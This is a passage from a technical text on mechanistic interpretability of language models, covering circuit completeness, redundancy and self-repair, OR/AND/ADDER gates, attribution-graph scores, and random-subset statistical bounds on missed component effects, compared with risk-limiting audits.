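A circuit can also fail on ordinary variants of its own task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, the complexity or the subject matter, and found a separate circuit for each variant in up to three models. They tested each circuit on related variants. Both circuits transferred in 43 of the 136 pairs, only one in 86, and neither in 7.

One task lists objects in boxes and asks what a particular box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The components outside the circuit were the same in both tests, but their joint effect was 7% of the measured behaviour on questions about the first object and 73% on questions about the eighth.

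## Completeness, redundancy and the joint effect of what was left out

A faithfulness test keeps the whole circuit intact, so it cannot detect components, such as the Backup Name Movers in the IOI circuit, that contribute only when part of the circuit fails. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a second criterion, completeness, which requires a circuit to contain everything the model uses for the task.

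### Testing every subset

To test completeness, one damages the circuit and the full model in the same way and compares the results. In the form given by Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, a circuit C in a model M is complete if

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small for every subset K of C

F is the average behaviour measure, C \ K is the circuit without the components in K, and M \ K is the full model without them. If K is empty, comparing the two is an ordinary faithfulness test. If K contains the three Name Movers, GPT-2 small still does well because the backups take over, but a circuit that omits the backups fails, so the difference in F is large. Wang and colleagues report that their 26 heads did much better than a naive circuit that was also faithful, but still failed the hardest tests.

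A circuit of k components has 2^k subsets, and testing each subset takes two runs per prompt. For a circuit of 26 heads, that means 67 million subsets, which would take 37 hours per prompt at a thousand runs a second. A circuit of 100 components has about 10^30 subsets, too many to test. Subsets can be sampled at random instead, but Yu and colleagues consider this unreliable.

Suppose a backup outside the circuit takes over only when three particular circuit components are all missing, and it needs ten other circuit components for its input. Removing a set K of components from both the circuit and the model then reveals the backup only if K contains all three and none of the ten. If K also contains any of the ten, the circuit and the model both fail, and the difference between them is zero. If each component has an even chance of being in K, one subset in 8,192 reveals the backup, and 100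 random subsets have a 1.2% chance of including one that does. The best possible inclusion rate, 3/13, improves the odds only to about 1 in 1,100 per subset.

This calculation doesn't depend on the size of the backup's effect, so random subsets are no more likely to reveal a large backup than a small one. Averaging the differences over subsets can then obscure a backup that one of them does reveal, because a gap of 4 logits in one subset out of 100 adds only 0.04 to the average. Choosing K deliberately works much better, as when Wang and colleagues ablated all the Name Movers at once, but it requires knowing which components do the same job.

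### Ablating the circuit itself

Yu and colleagues prefer a simpler test, the case K = C. They ablate the entire circuit and measure how well the rest of the model does the task. If the circuit is complete, performance should fall to about chance. Performance often stayed adequate when they ablated circuits found by earlier patching methods, so those circuits had left out something the model could use.

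In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small five-layer model on children's stories. Only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP can be active at once. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model assigns "eat" a probability of 98%. A circuit of 11 neurons, with all the others set to zero, kept 95% of that probability. Ablating those 11 neurons instead left 20% of the original probability, compared with 99.8% after ablating 11 random neurons.

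These two numbers together also provide a check on additivity. If effects are additive, and f is the normalised score used for faithfulness, then

f(C) + f(M \ C) = 1

because every component belongs to exactly one of the two halves. A sum above 1 suggests that the halves can partly replace each other, and a sum below 1 that they need each other. For "eat" the sum is about 1.15, if we take the fully ablated probability as zero. For "She brushed her hair and looked in the", which the model completes with "mirror", three neurons kept 96% of the probability, but ablating them left 90.5%. The sum is 1.87, and Korznikov and colleagues conclude that redundant pathways support the same word.

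Part of this apparent redundancy comes from the use of probabilities. Ablating the three "mirror" neurons lowered the probability by only about 10 percentage points, from 99.9% to about 90%, but this is a large drop in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), from about 6.9 to 2.2. The "mirror" results would be additive in log-odds if the model with every neuron ablated still gave "mirror" a probability of 10–25%. That seems high for a single word, so some of the redundancy is probably real. For "eat", the probability required for additivity is only about 6%, so a sum of 1.15 is weak evidence of any redundancy.

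A third prompt shows that a circuit's faithfulness may be a poor guide to whether the model has a backup. The model completes "She put on her shoes and ran out the" with "door". A 20-neuron circuit kept 91% of the probability by itself, but removing it still left 71%. Removing a 27-neuron circuit left at most 20%, although that circuit's faithfulness was still below 95%. The larger circuit therefore included neurons that had sustained the behaviour when the smaller one was removed, but including them raised faithfulness by at most a few points.

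Ablating the circuit can also give a misleadingly good result. Suppose a component A feeds both B₁ and B₂, and either can produce the behaviour. The circuit {A, B₁} is perfectly faithful, and removing it destroys the behaviour because B₂ no longer has any input. The circuit therefore passes both tests without containing B₂, and the gap would appear only when testing the subset K = {B₁}. The first MLP block in GPT-2 small is a bottleneck of this kind. It is the only MLP block whose removal alone ruined IOI, so any circuit that included it would do well on the removal test, whatever else it lacked.

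### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes redundancy in terms of logic gates, where several sending components feed one receiver. In an AND gate the receiver needs all the senders, in an OR gate any one is enough, and in an ADDER gate their contributions sum. The table shows the results for two senders, A₁ and A₂, that together produce a logit difference of 4. "Restore one" means ablating both and then restoring either one.

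| Gate | Ablate A₁ | Ablate A₂ | Ablate both | Restore one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0 | −4 | +4 |
| AND | −4 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| ADDER | −2 | −2 | −4 | +2 |

In the OR gate, each component has an effect of zero when measured alone, but their joint effect is the whole behaviour. Measuring more precisely or on more prompts would not reveal the joint effect, because each individual effect is in fact zero. Fitting a tail to the individual effects would not reveal it either, because the two zeros lie below any cutoff and the fitted tail index would be the same without the gate.

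The situation is worse if the circuit includes A₁ and leaves out A₂. The largest, total and joint missed effects are then all zero because they are measured with A₁ intact, even though A₂ can produce the full behaviour by itself. To detect a backup for a component inside the circuit, one has to ablate that component first and then measure the backup's effect.

Common search methods tend to create this situation. Chen and colleagues show that the smallest faithful circuit contains only one connection from each OR gate, so a search that rewards faithfulness and small size favours discarding the rest. If a greedy search ablates A₁ first, the output doesn't change, so the search removes A₁ permanently. A₂ is then essential, so the search keeps it. If it tested A₂ first, it would keep A₁ instead. Attribution patching from the clean prompt misses both because it estimates each component's effect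 with the other intact.

Chen and colleagues recommend running each search twice, once by ablating components in the clean run and once by restoring them in the reference run. This roughly doubles the computation. They class connections that only ablation finds as AND, those that only restoration finds as OR, and those that both find as ADDER. The sorting works only if the two searches are about equally strict, so Chen and colleagues set both to select the same number of connections.

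They tested the idea with three discovery methods on GPT-2 small. At the same circuit size, removing a two-way circuit damaged the model more than removing an ordinary one, but the two kinds were about equally faithful. The two-way circuits also varied less between random seeds. With 1,000 edges on IOI, a pair of ordinary circuits found by Edge Pruning differed on average in about 90 more edges than a pair of two-way circuits. For attribution patching the gap was only about 5 edges, as one would expect if that method rarely finds OR connections.

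In the IOI circuit, OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, while AND gates often joined heads with different functions. How common each gate is remains less clear, because the greedy method found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER gates, while Edge Pruning found far more ADDER gates. We therefore can't use these proportions to determine how much of a model is redundant.

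Searching in both directions still misses some combinations. Suppose the behaviour needs either both A₁ and A₂ or both A₃ and A₄. Ablating any one of the four changes nothing, because the other pair still works. Restoring any one from a fully ablated state also changes nothing, because its partner is missing. All eight measurements are zero, yet ablating all four destroys the behaviour. A network could easily contain such a structure, since it is two copies of a two-step route. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that each gate's receiver connects directly to the output.

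Testing pairs is not a general solution. If three components are interchangeable, their single and pair effects are all zero. Moreover, 10,000 components form about 50 million pairs and 167 billion triplets.

### Self-repair

In an OR gate, both components always carry the signal. In self-repair, a later component instead changes its behaviour because an earlier one is missing. The Backup Name Movers work this way.

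Suppose a head contributes 2.0 logits, and a backup that normally contributes nothing supplies 1.6 when the head is missing. Ablating the head alone lowers the logit difference by 0.4, ablating the backup alone does nothing, and ablating both lowers it by 2.0. Because of this self-repair, ablating one component at a time captures only a fifth of the main head's contribution and none of the backup's. In a long ranking, the main head could therefore fall below the cutoff.

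A component's importance can depend heavily on which other components are active. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, measured this for ten heads of the IOI circuit. They ran GPT-2 with each of the 1,024 subsets of these heads active, and replaced the outputs of the rest of the ten with averages. Restoring head 10.0, a Name Mover, changed the logit difference by −0.25 to +0.78, depending on which of the other nine were active. For head 8.6, an S-Inhibition head, the change ranged from +0.32 to +1.82.

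When the other nine heads were ablated, restoring head 10.0 changed the logit difference by −0.24, almost the bottom of its range. Aghilar and colleagues describe such heads as nearly undetectable by patching one head at a time. However, their single-head score is the effect of restoring a head after ablating the rest of the group. The more usual score, the effect of ablating a head in an intact model, might rank the heads differently.

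Their results only partly agree with those of Chen and colleagues. Duplicate Token and Induction heads, which send the same signal by different routes, were the most redundant pairing. But pairs of Name Movers, which do the same job, scored higher for cooperation than for redundancy (0.27 against 0.17 on their scales). So we can't predict how two heads' effects combine just from knowing that they have the same role.

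### When single effects overstate or understate the joint effect

Let D(S) be the behaviour lost when one ablates a set S, and D(n | S) the extra loss from ablating n as well. For any number of components,

D({1, …, k}) = D(1) + D(2 | 1) + … + D(k | 1, …, k − 1)

Summing the single losses replaces each extra loss, such as D(2 | 1), with the same component's single loss, D(2). The sum is an upper limit on the joint loss if no extra loss exceeds the corresponding single loss, and a lower limit if none is smaller.

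Single effects overstate the joint effect when components lie on the same path. If A feeds B and they have no other path to the output, ablating either one breaks the path, and ablating the other has no further effect. The joint effect of two such components is half the sum of their single effects, and for three it is a third. Single effects also overstate the joint effect when the measure reaches a floor, as accuracy does at chance, or when effects of opposite sign cancel.

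Single-component effects understate the joint effect when components can replace each other. A measure with a threshold, such as accuracy, can produce the same pattern without any redundancy. Suppose the logit difference is 4 and three components each contribute 1.5. Ablating any one or two leaves the right answer ahead, so accuracy does not change. Ablating all three brings the logit difference to −0.5, and the answer is wrong. The effects are additive in logits, but each component's individual effect on accuracy is zero.

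Kendiukhov measured departures from additivity in Geneformer by ablating groups of features and recording how features in layer 17 responded. The joint effect averaged 0.74 times the sum of the absolute single effects for pairs and 0.59 times for triplets. There were only eight triplets, but the joint effect was smaller than the sum in 94% of 5,000 comparisons and larger in only seven.

Kendiukhov interprets this as redundancy, with each feature carrying a copy of the same information. But if any one copy were enough, as in an OR gate, ablating one would do little harm and the ratio would be above 1. We would expect ratios below 1 from features on the same path. Each triplet combined features from layers 0, 5 and 11 that mostly belonged to the same biological pathway, so the earlier ones may well have acted through the later ones. The ratios would be 0.74 and 0.59 if 50–60% of each feature's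 effect were shared with the others and the rest were additive. Effects of opposite sign may also have lowered the ratios. Kendiukhov measured the responses of later features, in standard deviations, rather than changes in the model's output.

A second data set comes from physics. In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) studied a small transformer with 16 attention heads that identifies sprays of particles produced by top quarks. They ablated pairs of heads from a six-head circuit. For two heads in the first layer, the joint loss was 0.73 logits, while the single losses summed to 2.24. They too attribute the smaller joint loss to redundancy, arguing that one head compensates when the other is missing. But compensation would make the single losses small and the joint loss comparatively large.

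The figure of 0.73 may also be a mistake. The published sums determine the loss from ablating each head alone, which is 1.51 for one of these heads and 0.73 for the other. The joint loss therefore equals the loss from ablating the weaker head alone. The same is true, to within rounding, for all four pairs whose heads share a layer, and the matching loss is always that of the head ranked lower in importance. This would happen if the code undid the first ablation whenever it ablated a second head in the same layer.

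The 11 pairs of heads in different layers do not have this problem. Their joint losses were 0.84 to 1.01 times the sums of their individual losses, so additivity seems a reasonable approximation for most of these pairs. The four lowest ratios all involved the most important head, which sends the strongest signals to the others. This fits the idea that components on the same path share part of their effect.

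Applying such ratios to the components outside a circuit is risky. Searches select components with large single effects, so they tend to include the members of an AND gate and leave out the members of an OR gate, whose single effects are small. Measurements inside circuits will therefore contain too many pairs whose single effects overstate the joint effect, while the unexamined part may contain many whose single effects understate it. The later MLP blocks in GPT-2 small are an example of the second case, because the model can still do IOI when any one of them is removed, but not when they are removed together.

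### Completeness scores for attribution graphs

"Completeness" has another meaning in work on attribution graphs, which trace how a model produces its output on a single prompt. To build one, researchers replace the model's MLP blocks with a transcoder, a separate network that predicts the blocks' outputs from a sparse set of features. They then calculate how strongly each active feature influences later features and the output.

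The transcoder's predictions are never exact, so the graph includes an error node for each layer and token position to represent the difference between the real MLP output and the prediction. Error nodes make the graph add up to the model's actual output. They influence later nodes, but the graph does not show what produced them or what information they contain.

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, use two scores for graphs whose features they have sorted into labelled groups. The completeness score is the share of nodes' incoming influence that comes from grouped features, weighted towards nodes that matter more to the output. The replacement score is the share of influence from the input tokens to the output that passes only through grouped features. The rest passes at some point through error nodes or ungrouped features.

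They tested this on Gemma-2-2B with the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Their automatic method placed 458 of 1,182 features in eight groups, while a human annotator had chosen 21 features in five groups.

| Grouping | Features | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 458 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Human | 21 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The replacement score is lower because a path with several steps counts as lost if any step goes through an error node or an ungrouped feature. If each step stays within the groups with probability c, a path of d steps does so with probability c^d. Both rows of the table fit this formula with d ≈ 3.4, so the two scores may measure much the same gap. The automatic grouping leaves 47% of the influence unaccounted for, and the score would be the same whether that influence was spread over hundreds of nodes or passed mostly through a few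 error nodes.

A higher score also made little difference to how well the groups could change the answer. Birardi and Paulo took prompts about 49 other states, suppressed the features for the original state, and amplified those for Dallas, Texas and Austin. The model switched to Austin in 40 cases with the automatic groups, 38 with the human ones and none with random features.

Neither score accounts for backup components, because a component that is inactive on the prompt has no influence in the graph. Both scores could be 1 even if a complete second route existed. The graph also keeps attention patterns fixed and leaves out how they arise. In IOI, the S-Inhibition heads work by changing where the Name Movers attend, so a graph that scores 1 on both could omit that step.

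### Several circuits for one behaviour

Redundancy can be so extensive that no single set of components is the circuit. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found one circuit for IOI in GPT-2, then searched again with a penalty for using the same edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each about 4% of the model's total. With all edges outside the circuit set to zero, each circuit gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name on every test prompt. The circuits shared only 96 edges, compared with about 46 expected for two random sets of those sizes.

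Both circuits also passed the removal test. Without the first one, the model's accuracy fell to 46%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. But the remaining model still contained 93% of the second circuit's edges, and the second circuit could do the task perfectly by itself. Either some of the 96 shared edges are essential, or the thousands of other active edges in the damaged model interfere with the second circuit. In either case, chance accuracy after removing a circuit does not rule out another circuit for the task.

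They then found 20 circuits for the task, and the set of edges common to all of them kept shrinking as they found more. One circuit had only three edges. None of the three was indispensable, because after excluding any one of them they could still find another circuit that worked well.

Chen, Jin and colleagues distinguish these results from the Backup Name Movers and from the hydra effect, described by McGrath and colleagues in 2023, in which another component takes over when an important head or layer is ablated. They argue that several mechanisms coexist in the normal model, and that redundancy is not just a response to damage.

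The evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that several circuits can do the task. Their method searches some 32,000 edges for a combination that gives the right answers, which is a kind of training, so it may assemble a working circuit from parts that the intact model does not use in that way. Choosing between two names is also an easy test, because a circuit can always choose the right name even when its logit difference is far from the model's. Two circuits with different edges may still carry out the same computation, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found for their copying task.

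An estimate of missed effects, however, depends on which circuit the search happened to find, because that determines which edges count as outside the circuit. Relative to the first of the two IOI circuits, 1,193 edges of the second count as missing. If the two circuits really are alternatives, those edges could have small effects, both individually and jointly, while the first circuit is intact, and still be enough, with the 96 shared edges, to perform the whole task.

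## Limiting missed effects by random tests

Attribution patching can rank a component with a large effect near the bottom, and a faithfulness score may not reveal the mistake. A researcher can guard against this by testing unexamined components at random, since a random choice doesn't depend on any ranking. Random tests also let the researcher make statements such as "with 95% confidence, no unexamined component has an effect above 0.1 logits". The strength of such a statement depends on the number of runs and on whether each run tests one component or many.

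### Testing components one at a time

Suppose 10,000 components outside a circuit are untested, and a researcher calls an effect large if it exceeds some threshold. The researcher tests 300 of these components, chosen at random, and finds no large effects. If 100 of the 10,000 had large effects, the chance of missing all of them would be about 0.99^300, or 5%. The researcher can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the components have large effects.

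That limit is of little use when effects are heavy-tailed, because a single component may matter more than all the others combined. A random sample of n of the 10,000 components has an n/10,000 chance of including that component, so a 95% chance requires 9,500 tests.

| Components with large effects | Tests needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 290 |
| 10 | about 2,590 |
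| 2 | about 7,760 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

The number of tests in the last row grows in proportion to the number of components. For the 2.7 billion neuron nodes of Chinchilla 70B, it would be about 2.6 billion per prompt pair. A smaller sample provides very little evidence that no large effect was missed. If the researcher initially thinks there is a 10% chance that exactly one of the 10,000 components has a large effect, 300 tests that don't find it reduce that chance only to 9.7%. Those tests also put no limit on how large the missed effect could be.

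### Patching random subsets

Kramár and colleagues get more information from each run by patching many components at once. Their diagnostic produces an upper limit on the largest missed effect, in these steps:

1. Rank all components with AtP\*, which is attribution patching with the fixes for saturation and cancellation, and set aside the top K.
2. Form a random subset of the rest, including each component independently with a small probability p.
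3. Choose a random prompt pair, patch the whole subset at once, and record the change in the behaviour measure.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are m results.
5. For each component n, compute i₊, the average result for subsets that contain n, and i₋, the average for subsets that don't. If effects are additive, the other components contribute equally to both averages, on average, so i₊ − i₋ is an estimate of I(n).
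6. Use Welch's t-test, which compares two averages whose spreads may differ, to check whether the effect of n could be as large as some threshold θ.
7. Take the largest p-value among all the components outside the top K.
8. Find the smallest θ for which that p-value is below 0.05. This is the 95% upper limit.

The test statistic in step 6 is

t = (θ − |i₊ − i₋|) / √(s₊²/c₊ + s₋²/c₋)

Here c₊ and c₋ are the numbers of subsets with and without n, and s₊ and s₋ are the standard deviations of their results. The denominator is the standard error of the estimated effect. Suppose a component has an estimated effect of 0.010 with a standard error of 0.004. For θ = 0.020, t is 2.5 and the p-value is about 0.6%, so an effect that large is unlikely. At θ = 0.0166 the p-value reaches 5%, which makes 0.0166 the upper limit for this component. Each component has a limit of its own, and the diagnostic reports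 the largest of them. (An appendix to the paper describes the last step as a search for the largest θ, but the main text correctly has the smallest.)

This diagnostic needs no correction for the number of tests, although running 100,000 tests usually requires one. The reported limit can be too low only if the limit for the component with the largest missed effect is too low, which happens at most 5% of the time if the assumptions of the test hold.

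Kramár and colleagues tested the diagnostic on Pythia-12B after setting aside the top 1,024 components, and compared its limits with the true effects. They plotted the limits at 90%, 99% and 99.9% confidence. On a single prompt pair where AtP\* had missed a fairly large effect, the diagnostic detected the largest false negative reasonably early. AtP\* had missed nothing large on a set of many prompt pairs, and there the limit kept falling with more runs.

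The diagnostic takes relatively little compute for a set of prompt pairs because each run uses only one pair. Measuring the top 1,024 components exactly on all 120 pairs of the small IOI set would take about 123,000 runs, and Kramár and colleagues report that the diagnostic takes substantially less compute than this kind of exact measurement. The comparisons with true effects are encouraging, but a 99% limit should fail in one case out of 100, and a few curves are not enough to show whether it fails more often.

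### How one large effect blurs the others

The precision of the diagnostic depends on the effects it is trying to limit. Suppose effects are additive and all runs use one prompt pair. The result for a subset is then the sum of its members' effects. Each component j is in the subset with probability p, so it contributes p(1 − p) · I(j)² to the variance. Among subsets that contain n, and equally among those that don't, the variance of the results is

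V = p(1 − p) · Σ I(j)², summed over all j other than n

On average, mp of the m subsets contain n and m(1 − p) don't. The squared standard error of i₊ − i₋ is therefore about

V/(mp) + V/(m(1 − p)) = V/(mp(1 − p)) = Σ I(j)² / m

The probability p cancels, which leaves

standard error ≈ √(Σ I(j)² / m)

Suppose 100,000 unexamined components have an effect of 0.001 each. Their squared effects sum to 0.1, so with 10,000 runs the standard error is 0.003. The largest of the 100,000 noisy estimates will typically be about 4.5 standard errors from zero, and the confidence limit adds another 1.6, so the diagnostic would give a limit of about 0.02. This limit is 20 times the true largest effect but still useful. Testing components one at a time would have taken 95,000 runs to exclude a single large effect.

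If one more component has an effect of 5, the squared effects sum to 25.1 and the standard error for all the other components rises to 0.05. The upper limits on their effects rise from 0.02 to 0.3 or more. To restore the original precision only by adding runs, the researcher would need about 250 times as many.

The large component does not make its own estimate less precise, however, because the sum leaves out n. So the diagnostic would give a limit slightly above 5, and the researcher could see which component was responsible. After measuring that component exactly, the researcher can subtract its effect from the result of every subset that contained it and recompute the other limits.

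Testing random subsets is far more efficient than testing components individually when looking for a single dominant component. With an inclusion probability of p = 0.01, 300 subsets have a 95% chance of including any given component at least once, however many components there are. Identifying the dominant component takes more subsets. After about 730, the chance that any of 100,000 other components was in exactly the same subsets is below 5%. These numbers assume that the dominant component's effect is clearly distinguishable from the combined effect of everything else in the subset.

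### Interactions and rare prompts

Patching 1% of 100,000 components means changing about 1,000 of them at once, so the estimates depend heavily on additivity. Kramár and colleagues work out the error when pairs of components interact. The interaction of two components is their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects. On average, the estimate for n is then

I(n) + p · (the sum of n's interactions with all other unexamined components)

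If two components form an OR gate with separate effects of 0 and a joint effect of −4 logits, their interaction is −4 logits. With p = 0.01, each component's estimated effect would average only −0.04 logits. A limit of 0.1 on the largest missed effect would then be correct but badly misleading about the joint effect. Separate effects can also rank components in the wrong order. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that on IOI, GPT-2's Backup Name Movers scored 0.74 when patched on their own, while the main Name Movers scored only 0.14.

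Many weak interactions can also hide a separate effect. If a component has an interaction of 0.0001 with each of 100,000 others, its estimate shifts by 0.1, so a true effect of −0.1 would look like zero. More runs would not help, because the shift doesn't depend on m. A researcher could instead run the diagnostic with p = 0.01 and again with p = 0.03. If components interact only in pairs, the shift is proportional to p, and this combination removes it:

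I(n) ≈ (3 × estimate at p = 0.01 − estimate at p = 0.03) / 2

Larger values of p would make interactions easier to see, but Kramár and colleagues found that values above 0.03 consistently worked worse for finding the components with the largest effects.

Some evidence suggests that additivity is a good approximation for random subsets. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, studied three image classifiers with 2,306 to 82,944 components (convolutional filters or rows of weight matrices). For each image, they set random subsets of 5% or 10% of the components to zero, recorded how the output changed, and used linear regression to give every component a fixed score. The sums of these scores correlated closely with the results for new random subsets, although Shah and colleagues call the additive form an "evident misspecification".

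Their scores describe what a component contributes when 5–10% of the others are also missing, which differs slightly from the effects defined here. Scores from ablating one component at a time predicted the results less well. The correlation can also be high when a few components are strongly redundant. Two interchangeable components fall into the same 5% subset only once in 400 runs, so their joint effect hardly changes the correlation. The regression doesn't save compute over exact measurement either, since it used 200,000 runs per image for the model with 82,944 components.

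Welch's test also assumes that the results in each group are roughly normal and not skewed. Kramár and colleagues say this tended to be true when they inspected their data, and suggest a bootstrap test as an alternative that is more reliable but takes more computation. The assumption can fail badly if a component matters only on rare prompts.

Suppose one component has an effect of 5 logits on one prompt pair in 100 and none on the others, so its average effect is 0.05. Each run has a 1% chance of including the component in its subset and a 1% chance of using a prompt pair on which the component matters. The chance that none of 10,000 runs does both is 37%. In that case, if the other 100,000 components each have an effect of 0.001 on every pair, the diagnostic would give a limit of about 0.02, less than half the component's true average effect. A limit meant to fail at most 5% of the time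 would therefore fail at least 37% of the time. A bootstrap would also fail here, as it does for averages over prompts.

### Why a sample cannot limit a mean by itself

No other test would have solved this problem without further assumptions. Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved a general impossibility result. As Romano and Wolf (2000) put it in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency*, no effective or bounded confidence interval for a mean is possible without some restriction on the distribution. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, gives the version for absolute effects: knowing that values cannot be negative is not enough to get a useful upper limit on their mean.

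Suppose a method turns 300 random draws into an upper limit on the mean, and the limit is claimed to be correct at least 95% of the time for any distribution. For one distribution with a mean of 0.001, the method usually gives a limit of 0.01. If that distribution changes slightly, so that one draw in 10,000 equals a million, the mean rises above 100, but 97% of samples contain no such draw and look exactly as they did before. To be correct 95% of the time for the new distribution, the method must therefore give a limit above 100 for most of the samples without such a draw. The same argument works with a billion in place of a million, so no finite limit is safe.

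The theorem concerns independent draws from an unknown distribution, but the same argument applies to a random sample of a network's components. If one of 10,000 components has an enormous effect, a random sample of 300 misses it 97% of the time. When it does, the average and spread of the sampled effects give no information about that component.

If the maximum effect of a component is known, random tests can limit the total missed effect, but the limit may be too high to be useful. Suppose no component can change the logit difference by more than 10, and all 300 measured effects are zero. At 95% confidence, up to about 1% of the 10,000 components may still have effects of up to 10 logits each, so the limit on the total missed effect is about 1,000 logits. A tighter limit requires either a lower maximum for most components or an assumption about the shape of the tail.

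### From the largest effect to the total

In the example with 100,000 components, a limit of 0.02 logits on the largest missed effect still allows a total of up to 2,000 logits, while the true total is 100.

The same runs contain information that gives a better limit, if effects are additive and the runs use one prompt pair. The variance of the subset results is p(1 − p) times the sum of all squared effects, so the researcher can estimate that sum from the spread. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, N effects satisfy

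total missed effect ≤ √(N · Σ I(j)²)

In the example, this gives √(100,000 × 0.1) = 100, which is the true total. The limit equals the true total only when all effects are the same size. If one component had an effect of 0.32 and the others had none, the squared effects would still sum to about 0.1 and the limit would still be about 100, but the true total would be 0.32. We can tell 100,000 tiny effects from one moderate effect using the estimates for individual components, but not using the spread of the results.

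Interactions also change the spread. When additivity is in doubt, the researcher may prefer to estimate the total from components measured one at a time. If effects are heavy-tailed, a uniform sample usually misses the components that make up most of the total, so it is better to sample components more often when they are likely to have large effects.

### Sampling in proportion to an estimate

Attribution patching provides a cheap estimate for every component, so the researcher can make each component's chance of selection proportional to that estimate. Dividing each measured effect by its chance of selection then corrects for the unequal chances. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator:

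estimated total = Σ |I(n)| / π(n), summed over the components in the sample

Here π(n) is the probability that the sample includes component n. A component with effect |I(n)| contributes |I(n)|/π(n) to the sum with probability π(n) and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is |I(n)|. The estimator is therefore correct on average for any selection probabilities, as long as every component with an effect has some chance of being selected.

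The following table shows an invented case in which the researcher draws one of four components. The fourth component, D, appears twice, once with an accurate estimate and once as a false negative. "Weighted" means the chance of drawing each component is proportional to its estimate. "Half uniform" means the researcher tosses a coin to choose between a weighted draw and one that gives all four an equal chance.

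| Component | Estimate | True effect | Weighted: chance | Weighted: estimated total | Half uniform: chance | Half uniform: estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.55 | 50% | 1.10 | 37.5% | 1.47 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.27 | 30% | 0.90 | 27.5% | 0.98 |
| C | 0.19 | 0.19 | 19% | 1.00 | 22% | 0.86 |
| D, accurate | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1% | 1.00 | 13% | 0.08 |
| D, false negative | 0.01 | 2.00 | 1% | 200 | 13% | 15.4 |

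If the estimate for D is accurate, the true total is 1.02, and a single weighted draw always gives a figure between 0.90 and 1.10. A uniform draw would give anything from 0.04 to 2.20. When the chances are exactly proportional to the true effects, every draw gives the true total.

If D is a false negative, the true total is 3.01, but 99% of weighted draws still give a figure close to 1. Averaging 20 draws doesn't help much. In 82% of such sets, D is never drawn, so the average is about 1 and looks precise because the draws agree closely. If D is drawn once, the average jumps to about 11. The estimator is still correct on average, but almost no set of 20 draws gives an answer near 3.

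Making half the draws uniform raises the chance of selecting D on each draw from 1% to 13% and lowers the chance that 20 draws all miss it to 6%. It also limits the weight on any component's effect to twice what it would be under uniform sampling, however low the component's estimate. The result is somewhat less precise when the estimates are good, as with A and the accurate D (last column).

With many components, the mixture reduces the error when a false negative is drawn, but it is still unlikely to draw it. Suppose one of 10,000 components is a false negative with a millionth of the total estimated effect. The chance of drawing it in 300 draws is 0.03% if all are weighted and 1.5% if half are uniform. If it is drawn, the estimator multiplies its effect by about 66 with the mixture, instead of 3,300. The other 98.5% of the time, the estimated total is too low by the component's full effect.

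### What auditors know in advance

Auditors face a similar problem. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) notes that errors in financial and electoral records are typically zero or small but can be large, so approximations that assume a particular distribution can be very inaccurate. Auditors commonly respond by choosing items with probability proportional to the largest error each could contain, which in a financial audit is the item's recorded dollar value.

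This works because an item cannot be overstated by more than its recorded value. If a company records a payment of $500 and received nothing, the overstatement is $500. Suppose an auditor draws 300 times from records worth $10 million, with chances proportional to recorded value, and finds no errors. If more than 1% of the total value were overstated, each draw would have more than a 1% chance of landing on an item with an error, and the chance of drawing 300 correct items would be below 5%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the total overstatement is at most about $100,000. A single huge error does not invalidate this bound, because only an item with a huge recorded value could contain one, and the auditor is likely to draw such an item.

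Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, develop limits of this kind that stay valid however often the auditor looks at them, so the auditor can stop as soon as the range of possible misstatement is narrow enough. After the auditor checks each transaction, they also apply a limit that needs no statistics, because the total misstatement is at least what the auditor has already found and at most that amount plus the value of everything still unchecked. In their simulations, uniform sampling without this limit required checking every transaction to reach the target precision, while sampling by recorded value allowed the audit to stop earlier.

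Only half of that statistics-free limit applies to circuits. The effects measured so far give a minimum for the total missed effect but no maximum, because an unmeasured component has no recorded value that caps its effect. The closest equivalent is the bound Zhang and Wang derived for the error of attribution patching, but unlike an auditor's limit, it sometimes fails.

Shekhar and colleagues also consider an auditor with an AI system that predicts how much of each transaction is misstated. If the prediction is always within a known percentage of the truth, the auditor can sample in proportion to the predicted misstatement and get a narrower range. Without such a guarantee, the auditor must allow for the worst possible ratio between truth and prediction, and the range can become very wide. Attribution patching has no such guarantee.

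Their solution for unreliable predictions is to leave them out of the sampling and use them to reduce noise afterwards. The method compares predictions with results on the sampled items and gives the predictions more weight the better they correlate. If the predictions turn out to be worthless, it learns to ignore them. A circuit researcher could do something similar with a uniform sample of components:

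estimated total = sum of all estimates + N × (average of true effect minus estimate in the sample)

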